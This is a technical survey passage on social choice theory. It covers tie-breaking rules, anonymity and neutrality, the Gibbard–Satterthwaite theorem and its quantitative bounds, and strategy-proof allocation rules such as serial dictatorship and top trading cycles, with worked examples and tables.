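- **A coin.** If the vote is tied, a fair coin decides.

All three tie-breaking methods keep the rule truthful, because an extra vote for x never makes x less likely to win. The default violates neutrality, and the casting vote violates anonymity. The coin satisfies both, if they are defined in terms of the chances of winning, but it makes the rule random.

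A committee of four, one of whom is the chair, shows who gains and who loses. The members can vote in 16 ways, and six of these are ties. If all 16 are equally likely, the chances are:

| Tie-breaker | Option x wins | The chair is on the winning side | Each other member is on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default option x | 11/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |
| Chair's casting vote | 8/16 | 14/16 | 10/16 |
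| Fair coin | 8/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

The casting vote has the same effect as counting the chair's vote twice, but a chair who votes only when the others are tied has the same influence as any other voter. When the number of other voters is even and they are not tied, one option leads by at least two, so the chair's vote could not change the result. The rule is therefore simple majority with an odd number of people.

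Larger elections break ties in similar ways. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2016) considers several classical voting rules, including the Borda count, which adds up rank points. These rules guarantee a single winner only when there are two candidates and an odd number of voters. Otherwise they need a tie-breaker, usually either a fixed list of candidates, which violates neutrality, or one member's ranking, which violates anonymity. With three or more candidates, neither tie-breaker makes a rule such as plurality truthful in general.

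Bubboloni and Gori also study a compromise that divides the voters into subcommittees and the candidates into classes, and requires equal treatment only within each group. For example, when a committee has a president, a rule can be fully neutral and efficient and still treat the ordinary members alike, for any number of voters and candidates. Every renaming of the candidates changes the president's ranking, so no profile is symmetric, and that ranking can settle all ties. Dividing the candidates also helps. If three voters' ballots rotate a, b and c, the rule cannot choose a winner when all three candidates must be interchangeable, but it can when only a and b must be.

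### Breaking ties as evenly as possible

Where no rule can be anonymous, neutral and deterministic at every profile, a designer can still try to satisfy all three conditions wherever possible. Xia calls a rule "most equitable" if it does so at every profile that has a fixed-point decision. Xia proves that such a rule always exists, which isn't obvious, since a good choice at one profile might have ruled out a good choice at another. The proof, like the count of neutral rules, groups profiles that can be turned into one another by renaming candidates and exchanging voters. The designer chooses a fixed-point decision at one profile in each group and carries it over to the others.

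Listing all the groups in advance would take far too long, so Xia gives a procedure that works on one profile at a time. When a voting rule leaves several candidates tied:

1. Take each of the most common ballots in turn. Number the candidates in the order of that ballot, and rewrite the whole tally with these numbers.
2. Compare the rewritten tallies and keep the one that comes first in a fixed dictionary order.
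3. Among the tied candidates that are fixed-point decisions, elect the one with the lowest number in that tally.
4. If there are none, use some other tie-breaker.

The procedure does not use the names of candidates or voters until step 4. When voters rank all the candidates, its running time is polynomial in the number of voters and candidates.

The result may still be poor. Suppose voter 1 reports a, b, c and voter 2 reports b, c, a. Under plurality, a and b tie. Numbering the candidates by voter 1's ballot gives the tally {123, 231}, and numbering them by voter 2's gives {123, 312}. The first tally comes earlier in dictionary order, so a wins, even though b is ranked first and second while a is ranked first and last. Either winner would be consistent with symmetry, and a wins only because of the dictionary-order convention.

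The procedure isn't truthful either. If voter 2 reports c, a, b instead, a and c tie, and numbering the candidates by voter 2's ballot now gives the earlier tally. As a result c wins, and voter 2 truly prefers c to a.

Symmetries are harder to find with other kinds of ballot. Xia (2024), in *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules*, considers elections in which, for example, each voter approves two candidates. If we draw each candidate as a point and each ballot as a line between two points, a renaming of the candidates that preserves the tally is a symmetry of the drawing. Deciding whether any rule could treat such a profile symmetrically is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of determining whether two networks have the same shape. Xia's algorithm runs in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but still generally considered efficient. It outputs the winner and whether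 the choice respects both anonymity and neutrality. If the choice does not, no other rule could have done better at that profile.

### How often the usual tie-breakers fail

Large electorates rarely tie. If 100 people choose between two options by tossing fair coins, the chance of a tie is about 8%. For 10,000 people it is about 0.8%, because the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

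*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia 2020) extends this kind of estimate to three or more candidates without modeling votes as coin flips. An adversary picks each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a given set, trying to make a violation of anonymity or neutrality as likely as possible, and the ballots are then drawn at random. Every distribution in the set must give each ranking at least some minimum probability. If the uniform distribution is in the set or is a mixture of distributions in it, the worst-case probability of a violation shrinks no faster than 1/√n for plurality and similar scoring rules that break ties by a fixed list or a fixed voter's ranking.

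As a simple improvement, Xia proposes breaking ties with the most common ranking among those whose vote count no other ranking shares. This tie-breaker can fail only if every ranking's count equals that of some other ranking. There are m! rankings, so at least m!/2 such matches must occur together, and each contributes a factor of about 1/√n. The probability of a violation is therefore at most on the order of n^(−m!/4). Ignoring constant factors, which the theorems do not specify, that is about one in a million with three candidates and 10,000 voters, compared with one in a hundred for the usual methods. No rule has a better rate for an even number of candidates, but for three candidates the best possible rate is n^(−2), compared with n^(−1.5) for this method.

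These are worst-case growth rates in a model, and we can learn little from them about small groups. A committee of six or eight members can expect regular ties, so the choice between a default, a casting vote and a coin toss matters more there than in a large electorate.

### Ties outside elections

The same obstacle arises wherever someone must rank things that the data do not distinguish. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, treats chess tournaments, football leagues, elections and networks together. A tie-breaker receives the standings, which may contain ties, and some further information, such as the match results. It must return a strict ranking that keeps every order already settled by the standings. Feys proves that if even one possible input is symmetric, meaning that some renaming preserves it but changes one player into another, no such tie-breaker is neutral.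 (Feys calls the property "anonymity", since the names in question belong to the players being ranked.)

If a renaming preserves the input and turns x into y, a neutral tie-breaker's ranking must also stay the same under that renaming. If x ranks above y, then y must rank above whatever the renaming turns y into, and so on. After finitely many steps this chain returns to x, which would have to rank above itself. The same argument rules out ranking y above x.

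In one of Feys's examples, four teams play each other once. Team a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all by one goal, and each of the three beats d by one goal. No statistic computed from the results can separate a, b and c. A league must either accept the tie or break it by using the teams' names, drawing lots or bringing in outside information, such as a draw made before the tournament. A chair's casting vote in an election is also outside information, because an anonymous tally does not record which ballot is the chair's.

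Feys presents the theorem as sharper than Moulin's because it holds for every number of players or voters. Whether it does depends on which inputs are possible. Feys's examples of symmetric inputs include an empty ballot box and a tournament in which nobody has played. If exactly five voters each submit a strict ranking of three candidates, no tally is symmetric, and an anonymous and neutral rule can always return a strict ranking. An election also needs only a winner, not a strict ranking. If two voters report a, b, c and b, a, c, swapping a and b leaves the tally unchanged but changes every strict ranking, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot return one. It can still choose c as the winner.

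Feys also describes how a tie-breaker can sort the players into blocks without arbitrary choices. Two players share a block exactly when some symmetry of the input turns one into the other. A strict ranking that keeps each block together requires two further choices, the order within each block and the order of tied blocks. Feys calls both choices arbitrary, but only the first seems so. In one example, eight voters rank four candidates, and the blocks are {a, b} and {c, d}. Feys counts eight possible strict rankings and considers none better justified than the others. But all eight voters rank both a and b above both c and d, so four of the eight rankings reverse a unanimous preference.

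## Voting: truthful neutral rules and dictatorship

With two candidates, a voting rule can be truthful and neutral while letting voters share power. With three or more, a deterministic rule with both properties must let one voter decide every election, unless the designer knows that the ballots will follow certain patterns.

### Two candidates

Suppose there are two candidates, a and b, and no voter is indifferent. A deterministic rule is then fully described by its *winning coalitions*, the groups of voters who elect a when they vote for a and everyone else votes for b. For the same reason as under a quota, the rule is truthful exactly when every winning coalition still wins after another voter joins it.

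Neutrality also requires that if a coalition elects a by voting for a, it must elect b by voting for b. A coalition therefore wins exactly when its complement, the group of all other voters, loses.

With three voters there are 20 truthful rules, and four of them are neutral:

| How a gets elected | Truthful rules | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Always, or never | 2 | No |
| One fixed voter votes for a | 3 | Yes |
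| Two fixed voters both vote for a, or at least one of the two does | 6 | No |
| All three voters vote for a, or at least one does | 2 | No |
| One fixed voter and at least one other vote for a, or the fixed voter or both others do | 6 | No |
| At least two voters vote for a | 1 | Yes |

In each non-neutral row, swapping the candidates' names turns one version of the rule into the other. For example, if a needs all three votes to win and b needs only one, then under the swapped rule a needs only one and b needs all three.

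With three voters and two alternatives, the only truthful neutral rules are majority rule and dictatorship. Suppose voters 1 and 2 could each win alone. Voters 1 and 3 would then also win together, because extra support never hurts under a truthful rule. By neutrality, voter 2 would then lose alone, which is a contradiction. So at most one voter can win alone. If one can, that voter is a dictator, and if none can, every pair wins, which is majority rule.

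With four voters, 12 of the 168 truthful rules are neutral. Four are dictatorships, four ignore one voter and follow the majority of the other three, and four follow the majority after counting one voter's ballot twice. None of them treats all voters equally, because an anonymous and neutral rule cannot settle a two-against-two vote.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if voters may submit any strict ranking, every truthful deterministic rule with at least three possible winners is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the winner is always one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners.

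Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, give the full list of truthful deterministic rules. Either one fixed voter chooses from a fixed set of candidates, or only two candidates can ever win and extra support never hurts either of them. (A rule that always elects the same candidate belongs to the first type, with a set of one.)

The proof for two voters considers a truthful rule with at least three possible winners and uses *menus*. A voter's menu is the set of candidates the voter can get elected by changing their own ballot while the other ballots stay fixed.

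1. Voter 2 always gets their favourite from the menu that voter 1's ballot leaves them. Otherwise voter 2 could do better by casting a different ballot. The same holds with the voters exchanged.
2. Voter 2's menu always includes voter 1's favourite possible winner, x. Since x can win, some ballot of voter 2 allows voter 1 to elect x. Against that ballot, voter 1 gets x by reporting honestly, so voter 2 can get x elected too. It follows that x wins whenever both voters prefer it to all other possible winners.
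3. Voter 2's menu depends only on which possible winner voter 1 likes best. Suppose two ballots, P and Q, both put x first, but only P leaves z on the menu. If voter 2 ranks z first and x second, z wins against P and x wins against Q. If P is voter 1's true ranking, voter 1 gains by reporting Q.
4. Voter 2's menu contains either x alone or all possible winners. Suppose it contains y but not z. Let voter 1 rank x, z, y and voter 2 rank z, y, x, with any other candidates below these. Then y wins. If voter 1 put z first, z would win by step 2, and voter 1 prefers z to y.
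5. Whichever of these two cases holds for one favourite of voter 1 holds for all. Suppose voter 1 leaves only x on the menu by ranking x first, but leaves everything on it by ranking y first. If voter 1 ranks y, x, z and voter 2 ranks z first, z wins. Voter 1 would gain by putting x first, which elects x.

Voter 1 is a dictator if voter 2's menu always contains only voter 1's favourite, and voter 2 is a dictator if that menu always contains all possible winners.

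Steps 4 and 5 need a third candidate. With two candidates, a rule can elect a if at least one of two voters wants a. Voter 2's menu then contains only a when voter 1 votes for a, and both candidates when voter 1 votes for b. Step 5 excludes this mixture of menus when there are three possible winners. Neutrality excludes it even with two, because swapping the names a and b must turn the menu {a} into {b}.

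The theorem extends to more voters by induction. Suppose it holds for n − 1 voters, and merge voters 1 and 2 of a truthful n-voter rule by having them cast the same ballot. The merged rule is still truthful and has the same possible winners, so it has a dictator. Suppose first that the dictator is another voter, say voter 3. If the original rule elected a candidate w when voter 3 preferred another possible winner, w would still win after voters 1 and 2 both switched to the same ballot with w first. This contradicts voter 3 being the merged rule's dictator.

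Now suppose the merged voter is the dictator. For any fixed ballots of the other voters, voters 1 and 2 face a two-voter rule, so one of them decides. The same one must decide whatever the others' ballots, because a voter whose ballot could change which of the two decides would sometimes gain by lying when voters 1 and 2 have different favourites.

### What neutrality adds

The theorem allows truthful rules that are not dictatorships if only two candidates can win. Take three voters and three candidates, and elect whichever of a and b the majority prefers, ignoring c. This rule is truthful and treats all voters equally. It is not neutral, because if b wins and every voter then swaps b and c on their ballot, a neutral rule would elect c, but this rule never does. It elects a or b even if all three voters rank c first.

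Neutrality excludes every rule of this kind, because under a deterministic neutral rule f every candidate can win. Suppose a wins at a profile P, and let π be the renaming that swaps a with any other candidate b. Then f(πP) = πf(P) = b. With three or more candidates, a truthful deterministic neutral rule must therefore be a dictatorship, and the dictator must be free to choose any candidate.

For three voters and three candidates, there are 60 truthful rules. Three always elect the same candidate, and three are full dictatorships. The other 54 are contests between two candidates. There are three possible pairs, and for each pair the table above has 18 rules under which either candidate can win. Only the three full dictatorships are neutral.

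Real elections sometimes exclude a candidate by name. Mossel and Rácz mention a dead man who received 828 votes in a 2010 New York State Senate election, and a candidate for a Philadelphia court who was not a lawyer and so could not take the seat. A club could shortlist two candidates before its members vote, and the final ballot would be truthful. But whoever draws up the shortlist has much of the power. If the members' own rankings determine the shortlist and every candidate can still win, the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

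### Seven rules out of 729

With two voters and three candidates, we can check the result without the theorem. Each of the 729 neutral rules is fixed by its winners at the six profiles where voter 1 reports the ranking a, b, c. If voter 2 can never gain by lying, the winner at each of these profiles must be voter 2's favourite from the same menu of candidates. There are only seven non-empty menus, so at most seven of the 729 rules can be truthful.

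Under a neutral rule, renaming the candidates on voter 1's ballot renames those on the menu in the same way, so we can describe each menu by the positions of its candidates on that ballot. In the table, voter 1's true ranking is a, b, c.

| Voter 2 may choose voter 1's | Voter 2 reports | Winner if voter 1 is honest | A lie by voter 1 | Winner after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | Anything | a | None helps | – |
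| Second choice only | Anything | b | b, a, c | a |
| Third choice only | Anything | c | b, c, a | a |
| First or second choice | b, a, c | b | a, c, b | a |
| First or third choice | c, a, b | c | a, c, b | a |
| Second or third choice | a, b, c | b | b, a, c | a |
| Any candidate | Anything | Voter 2's favourite | None helps | – |

Only the rules in the top and bottom rows are truthful, and these are the dictatorships of voter 1 and voter 2. In the other five cases, voter 1 can misreport their ranking to keep an unwanted candidate off voter 2's menu or to put a better one on it.

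### How often a voter can gain

The theorem alone does not show that manipulation is common, since one profitable lie is enough to make a rule untruthful. For example, plurality with three voters and three candidates is neutral if ties go to voter 1's favourite. When two voters share a favourite, nobody can gain by lying. When all three favourites differ, voter 2 or voter 3 can gain if their second choice is the other's favourite. A profitable lie exists at 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six.

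Several results give lower bounds on how often general voting rules can be manipulated when each voter's ballot is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely. The bounds depend on the rule's distance ε from being truthful, which is the share of profiles at which the winner would have to change to turn it into a truthful rule, such as a dictatorship. The distance is needed because a rule that differs from a dictatorship at only a few profiles may be manipulable at very few.

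Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, define a voter's manipulation power as the chance that replacing their ballot with a random one gives them a better result. They prove that if a rule for three candidates differs from every dictatorship, and from every rule with at most two possible winners, on at least a fraction ε of profiles, then the voters' manipulation powers add up to at least a constant times ε⁶, or a constant times ε² if the rule is neutral. The neutral case is easier because a neutral rule elects each candidate at exactly a third of the profiles, so it is always far from any rule with only two possible winners. It can therefore be hard to manipulate only if it is close to a dictatorship.

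Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to neutral rules with four or more candidates, and Mossel and Rácz then removed the assumption of neutrality. With n voters and m candidates, the bounds are:

| Result | Rules covered | Quantity | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates | Sum of manipulation powers | C·ε⁶ |
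| Friedgut and colleagues | Three candidates, neutral | Sum of manipulation powers | C′·ε² |
| Isaksson and colleagues | Four or more candidates, neutral | Share of manipulable profiles | ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | Three or more candidates | Share of manipulable profiles | ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶) |

The bounds are too small to be useful as forecasts of how often a voter can manipulate a rule. With 100 voters, four candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻³⁰ for neutral rules and about 10⁻²⁸⁸ in general. Mossel and Rácz did not try to optimise their constants, and the gap between the bounds does not necessarily mean that non-neutral rules are harder to manipulate. Under plurality with n voters, the share of profiles at which a single voter can gain by misreporting shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

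The bounds of Isaksson and colleagues and of Mossel and Rácz fall only polynomially as voters and candidates are added, and the useful lies they cover require rearranging just four neighbouring candidates on one ballot. A computer that can evaluate the rule can therefore find a successful lie by random trials in polynomial time. This undermines some researchers' hope of protecting elections with rules under which a useful lie exists but is too hard to compute.

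But real ballots are not uniformly random. Friedgut and colleagues point out that for any rule, some distribution of ballots produces only profiles at which nobody can gain by misreporting. They also note that a few voters might have all the opportunities to manipulate.

### When some candidate beats all the others

Designers can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they know something about the voters' preferences. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If every profile that can occur has one, the designer can use the rule that elects that candidate, often called majority rule. This rule is neutral, and so is the restriction on profiles, because a profile with a Condorcet winner still has one after the candidates are renamed.

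Majority rule is truthful on these profiles. Suppose a wins and a voter prefers b to a. That voter is not part of the majority that prefers a to b, so the majority remains whatever they report, and b cannot become the Condorcet winner. The same argument works for groups of voters.

Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, proved that with an odd number of voters and at least three candidates, majority rule and dictatorships are the only truthful deterministic rules on this domain under which every candidate can win. The result does not assume neutrality.

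Neutrality does matter when the number of voters is even. The Condorcet winner then leads every rival by at least two votes, so no single voter can make someone else the Condorcet winner. Suppose a rule elects b when a is the Condorcet winner, a when b is, and the Condorcet winner otherwise. Nobody can gain by lying, because no voter alone can change the result. The rule treats voters equally and every candidate can win, but it is absurd. Neutrality excludes it. If a is the Condorcet winner and b and c swap names, a is still the Condorcet winner, so the rule still elects b, but neutrality requires it to elect c.

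Anonymity is also needed. With two voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if both have the same favourite. Electing voter 1's second choice is then truthful and neutral, since neither voter can report a different favourite without leaving the domain. In *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Powers and Wells (2023) settled the last open case of a theorem by Campbell and Kelly, so majority rule is now known to be the only truthful, anonymous and neutral rule on this domain for any number of voters, odd or even, when there are at least three voters and three candidates.

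### Lies that leave the domain

These results assume that a false report also produces a profile with a Condorcet winner, which a designer usually cannot enforce. Suppose three voters truly rank the candidates a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Candidate c beats both rivals. If voter 1 reports a, b, c instead, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so there is no Condorcet winner. If the rule then elects a, voter 1 gains.

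Electing another candidate does not prevent manipulation, because each candidate in the cycle is some voter's favourite. The winner's supporter might truly rank the other two candidates in the opposite order, in which case an honest report would produce a different Condorcet winner, and the supporter would do better by reporting the ranking from the cycle. So with three voters and three candidates, every deterministic rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one can be manipulated.

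Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, propose that when there is no Condorcet winner, the winner should be drawn at random from the smallest set of candidates who each beat everyone outside it. In a model with very many voters, they prove that if a domain has no majority cycles, no voter gains by reporting a ranking outside it. But they assume that the chance of a worse result is enough to deter a voter. In the example, a voter who values a at 10, c at 1 and b at 0 would prefer an equal chance of each candidate to a certain win for c.

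It's also hard to enlarge the domain. Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, consider connected domains that contain all profiles with a Condorcet winner and some others. Connected means roughly that we can get from any profile to any other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring candidates on one ballot without leaving the domain. On such a domain, with an odd number of voters, dictatorships are the only truthful deterministic rules under which every candidate can win.

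When the number of voters is even, Brandt and colleagues add a fixed ranking as an extra ballot to break majority ties, which makes the domain depend on the candidates' names. Counting the chair's ballot twice instead would keep the rule neutral and truthful wherever the resulting tally has a Condorcet winner, but it would treat voters unequally.

### Medians

In some domains, voters cannot misreport a preference outside the domain, because they report only their favourite candidate. For example, if candidates are arranged on a line and preferences are single-peaked, an odd number of voters can elect the median of their favourites. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* explains, that candidate is also the Condorcet winner.

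When preferences are single-peaked, two voters can reach a compromise that is impossible with unrestricted preferences. Suppose the candidates, in order, are Left, Middle and Right, and the rule elects the median of the two voters' favourites and Middle. If one voter favours Left and the other Right, Middle wins. The rule is truthful and treats both voters equally. Swapping Left and Right in the voters' preferences also swaps them in the outcome, and this is the only renaming of the candidates that keeps the preferences single-peaked.

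*The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) generalises the idea from a line to outcomes that differ in several properties. An outcome y lies between x and z if it has every property that x and z share. If x is a voter's favourite, the voter prefers y to z. Under a truthful rule that can elect every outcome, voters in effect vote on each property separately, and each property has its own winning coalitions.

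Their definition of neutrality requires all properties, including opposites, to have the same winning coalitions. This is stricter than symmetry under renaming. The rule with the extra vote for Middle does not meet their definition, because Left needs two votes to win but one vote is enough to stop it.

Nehring and Puppe prove that a truthful rule of this kind can be neutral without being a dictatorship exactly when every three outcomes have a median, an outcome that lies between each pair of them. Suppose a council decides separately whether to build a library, a pool and a park. The median of any three plans includes every project that at least two of them include, so an odd number of councillors can take a majority vote on each project.

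Suppose a committee may hire any of three applicants but must hire at least one. If three members each support only one applicant, and each a different one, majority voting on each applicant would reject all three, which is not allowed. The committee can instead hire every applicant supported by at least a third of the members. That rule is truthful and treats members equally, but it is not neutral because it makes hiring easier than rejecting. Neutrality is a stronger requirement than anonymity here. With unrestricted preferences, no candidate lies between two others, so no three candidates have a median. Nehring and Puppe obtain the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a special case.

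### When the outcome is a ranking

A hiring committee may want a ranking of all candidates instead of a single winner. Defining truthfulness then requires knowing which rankings each voter prefers. A common assumption is that voters want the result to be as close as possible to their own ranking in *Kemeny distance*, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders.

The Kemeny rule chooses a ranking that minimizes the total number of pairwise disagreements with the ballots. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, gives an example in which five voters report abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The rule returns dabc, which disagrees with the fourth voter on four pairs. If that voter reports cbda instead, the rule returns cdab, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three.

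A rule is *unanimous* if it ranks x above y whenever all voters do. Lederer proves that no anonymous rule is both truthful and unanimous if there are at least five candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search established the smallest cases, two voters with five candidates and four voters with four candidates, and induction extended the result to the rest. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the whole theorem.

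Lederer notes that Athanasoglou and colleagues constructed truthful, unanimous and neutral rules that are not dictatorships, so the theorem would be false if neutrality replaced anonymity. One reason more truthful rules are possible here than when choosing a single winner is that voters' preferences over the possible results are restricted. With four candidates there are 24 possible results, but only 24 of the 24! ways to order them can be a voter's true preference, one for each ranking of the candidates.

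With an even number of voters, requiring both anonymity and neutrality would make the impossibility trivial, because a tied vote can prevent such a rule from returning any strict ranking. Lederer's theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that break such ties by the candidates' names.

The theorem doesn't cover odd numbers of voters, and it fails for some of them. With four candidates and three or five voters, Lederer found anonymous, unanimous and truthful rules by computer search. With three candidates, the Kemeny rule is truthful if it breaks ties in a suitable way.

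## One item for each agent: neutrality and serial dictatorship

Voters all share one outcome, but agents who each receive a separate item, such as a dormitory room, compete only when they want the same one. Truthful rules can therefore divide power among the agents, even if agents may rank the items in any strict order. Neutrality excludes these rules when there are two agents, but with three or more it does so only if the rule must also be non-bossy.

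Suppose, unless stated otherwise, that there are as many items as agents, that each agent gets exactly one and that nobody pays.

### Two agents and two items

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each receive one of two items, a and b. Each agent prefers either a or b, so there are four preference profiles. At each profile a rule can give a to either agent, so there are 2^4 = 16 deterministic rules.

Choosing between the two divisions works like an election with two candidates. Agent 1 votes for the division that gives agent 1 item a by reporting a preference for a, and agent 2 votes for the same division by reporting a preference for b. The rule is truthful exactly when an additional vote for a division never makes the rule switch away from that division, and six rules meet this condition.

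Neutrality links the profile at which both agents prefer a to the one at which both prefer b, and it links the two profiles at which their favourites differ. The designer can therefore choose freely at only two profiles, which gives four neutral rules. Two rules are both truthful and neutral, and these are the two serial dictatorships. The table shows what agent 1 receives under every rule that has at least one of the properties:

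| Rule | Both prefer a | 1 prefers a, 2 prefers b | 1 prefers b, 2 prefers a | Both prefer b | Truthful | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses | a | a | b | b | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 chooses | b | a | b | a | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 1 owns a, agent 2 owns b; they swap if both gain | a | a | b | a | Yes | No |
| Agent 1 owns b, agent 2 owns a; they swap if both gain | b | a | b | b | Yes | No |
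| Agent 1 always gets a | a | a | a | a | Yes | No |
| Agent 1 always gets b | b | b | b | b | Yes | No |
| Agent 1 gets the item they like less | b | b | a | a | No | Yes |
| Agent 2 gets the item they like less | a | b | a | b | No | Yes |

The third row shows the rule that gave Ana and Ben first claim on one room each. It is truthful because agent 1 keeps a unless both agents report that they want to swap. By lying, agent 1 could only cause an unwanted swap or prevent a wanted one, and the same is true of agent 2. The rule is also Pareto efficient, since the only possible improvement is a swap that both agents want, and the rule makes that swap.

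As the rooms example showed, neutrality excludes this rule because each agent wins one of the two conflicts, so a neutral rule cannot balance the agents in this way.

Neutrality does not reduce how often agents get their favourite item. When both agents have the same favourite, one of them must go without it, so over the four profiles they can get their favourites at most six times out of eight. The four rules at the top of the table all reach six.

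The loss of balance is small if one item is much more popular than the other. Suppose each agent independently prefers a with probability 80%. If agent 1 chooses first, agent 1 always gets their favourite and agent 2 gets theirs 32% of the time. If agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b, agent 1 gets their favourite 96% of the time and agent 2 gets theirs 36% of the time. The two rules differ only when both agents want b, which happens 4% of the time.

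### Svensson's theorem

With two agents, every rule is non-bossy, because if one agent's item stays the same, so does the other's. With three or more agents, some rules are bossy. Svensson (1999) proved in *Strategy-proof allocation of indivisible goods* that when nobody owns the items beforehand, a rule is truthful, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial dictatorship.

A serial dictatorship has the three properties. The proof of the converse relies on *monotonicity*, which follows from truthfulness and non-bossiness. Monotonicity means that the outcome stays the same if agents change their rankings without moving any item from below the one they receive to above it. An agent who receives c can reorder the items above c, reorder those below it, or move items from above c to below it without changing the outcome.

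*Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains* proves monotonicity one agent at a time. Suppose an agent receives x, changes their ranking in one of the permitted ways and then receives a different item y. There are two cases:

- If the old ranking puts y above x, an agent who truly has the old ranking gains by reporting the new one.
- If the old ranking puts y below x, so does the new one. An agent who truly has the new ranking then gains by reporting the old one.

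Truthfulness rules out both cases, so the agent still receives x. By non-bossiness, nobody else's item changes either. The other agents can then change their rankings one after another in the same way.

The theorem follows in four steps:

1. Take the profile at which all agents rank the items in the same order: a, b, c and so on. Call whoever gets a the first agent, whoever gets b the second agent, and continue down the ranking.
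2. Any other ranking that all agents might share is a renaming of this one. By neutrality, the first agent always gets the top item of a shared ranking, the second agent gets the next item, and so on. **Only this step uses neutrality.**
3. Now take any profile P. Let the agents choose in the order found in step 1, and call the items they take x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. If all agents reported the shared ranking x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the k-th agent would get x_k by step 2.
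4. Let every agent switch from that shared ranking to their own ranking in P. The k-th agent took x_k as the best item left after x₁ to x_(k−1) had gone. So every item that this agent ranks above x_k in P is one of x₁ to x_(k−1), and the shared ranking also puts these above x_k. No new item has moved above x_k, so by monotonicity the outcome stays the same. At P, the rule therefore gives each agent what the serial dictatorship would.

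For example, suppose the order is 1, 2, 3, agents 1 and 3 report b, a, c, and agent 2 reports b, c, a. Choosing in turn, agent 1 takes b, agent 2 takes c and agent 3 gets a. By neutrality, the rule would give the same allocation if everyone reported b, c, a. When the agents return to their own rankings, agent 1 has nothing above b, and agents 2 and 3 have only b above their items. The shared ranking also had b above those items, so the allocation stays the same.

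The proof needs neutrality only at profiles where everyone reports the same ranking. With three agents and three items, these are six of the 216 profiles. *Breaking Ties among Equals*, which contains a proof of this form, credits Sen and Singh (2026) with a version of the theorem that assumes neutrality only at these profiles.

### Why the theorem does not assume efficiency

Giving each agent the same fixed item regardless of preferences is truthful and non-bossy but can be very inefficient. Svensson's theorem excludes such rules without assuming efficiency, because neutrality implies it when combined with truthfulness and non-bossiness. This matters when there are more items than agents, since step 1 would fail if the rule could leave a popular item unused.

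Suppose a truthful, non-bossy and neutral rule returns an allocation A, although another allocation B would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Let each agent move their item in B to the top of their ranking and their item in A to second place, or to the top if the two are the same. Call the resulting profile Q. By monotonicity, the rule still returns A at Q.

Next, we rename the items so that each agent's item in A takes the name of their item in B. By neutrality, the rule returns B at the renamed profile. The agents then return to their reports in Q, which put their items in B at the top. Nothing has moved above those items, so by monotonicity the rule must also return B at Q. But it returns A at Q, a contradiction.

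Similar results hold in some wider settings, including when agents receive several items. *Strategy-proof and nonbossy allocation of indivisible goods and money* finds that if the rule also distributes money, neutrality requires it to distribute the money the same way whatever the agents report, and the rule is again a serial dictatorship.

If agents may refuse every item, the designer has a little more freedom. A rule can let agent 1 choose first, followed by agents 2 and 3 if agent 1 takes an item, or by agents 3 and 2 if agent 1 takes nothing. This rule is neutral because taking nothing means the same under every renaming of the items. *Breaking Ties among Equals* reports Pycia and Ünver's 2022 result that rules of this kind are the only neutral ones that are truthful and non-bossy, never waste an item somebody wants, and never give anyone an item they would rather refuse.

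### Owners, heirs and brokers

Under a rule that isn't neutral, when all agents have the same preferences, which of them does best may depend on what those preferences are. The simplest such rule for more than two agents is *top trading cycles*, devised by David Gale. Each agent starts out owning one item. In each round, every agent points to the owner of their favourite remaining item. Because the number of agents is finite, at least one cycle must form. The agents in a cycle take their favourite remaining items and leave, and the rest start another round.

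Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c. Agent 1 likes b best, while agents 2 and 3 both like a best. Agents 1 and 2 point to each other's items, so they swap and leave, and agent 3 keeps c. Agent 3 cannot get a by lying. No agent can gain by lying, because each gets their favourite among the items that remain when they leave, and the earlier cycles would have formed whatever that agent had reported.

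If each agent owns one item beforehand, top trading cycles is the only truthful and efficient rule that never leaves anyone worse off than with their own item. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, cite this as a 1994 theorem by Ma. Svensson's paper contains a similar result next to the theorem on serial dictatorship.

A designer can also assign ownership of the items when agents start with no property rights. Pápai (2000), in *Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange*, studies rules that do this and then imitate trade between the owners. One agent may own several items, and when that agent leaves with one of them, other agents inherit the rest under a plan fixed in advance. A serial dictatorship is the special case in which one agent at a time owns all the remaining items.

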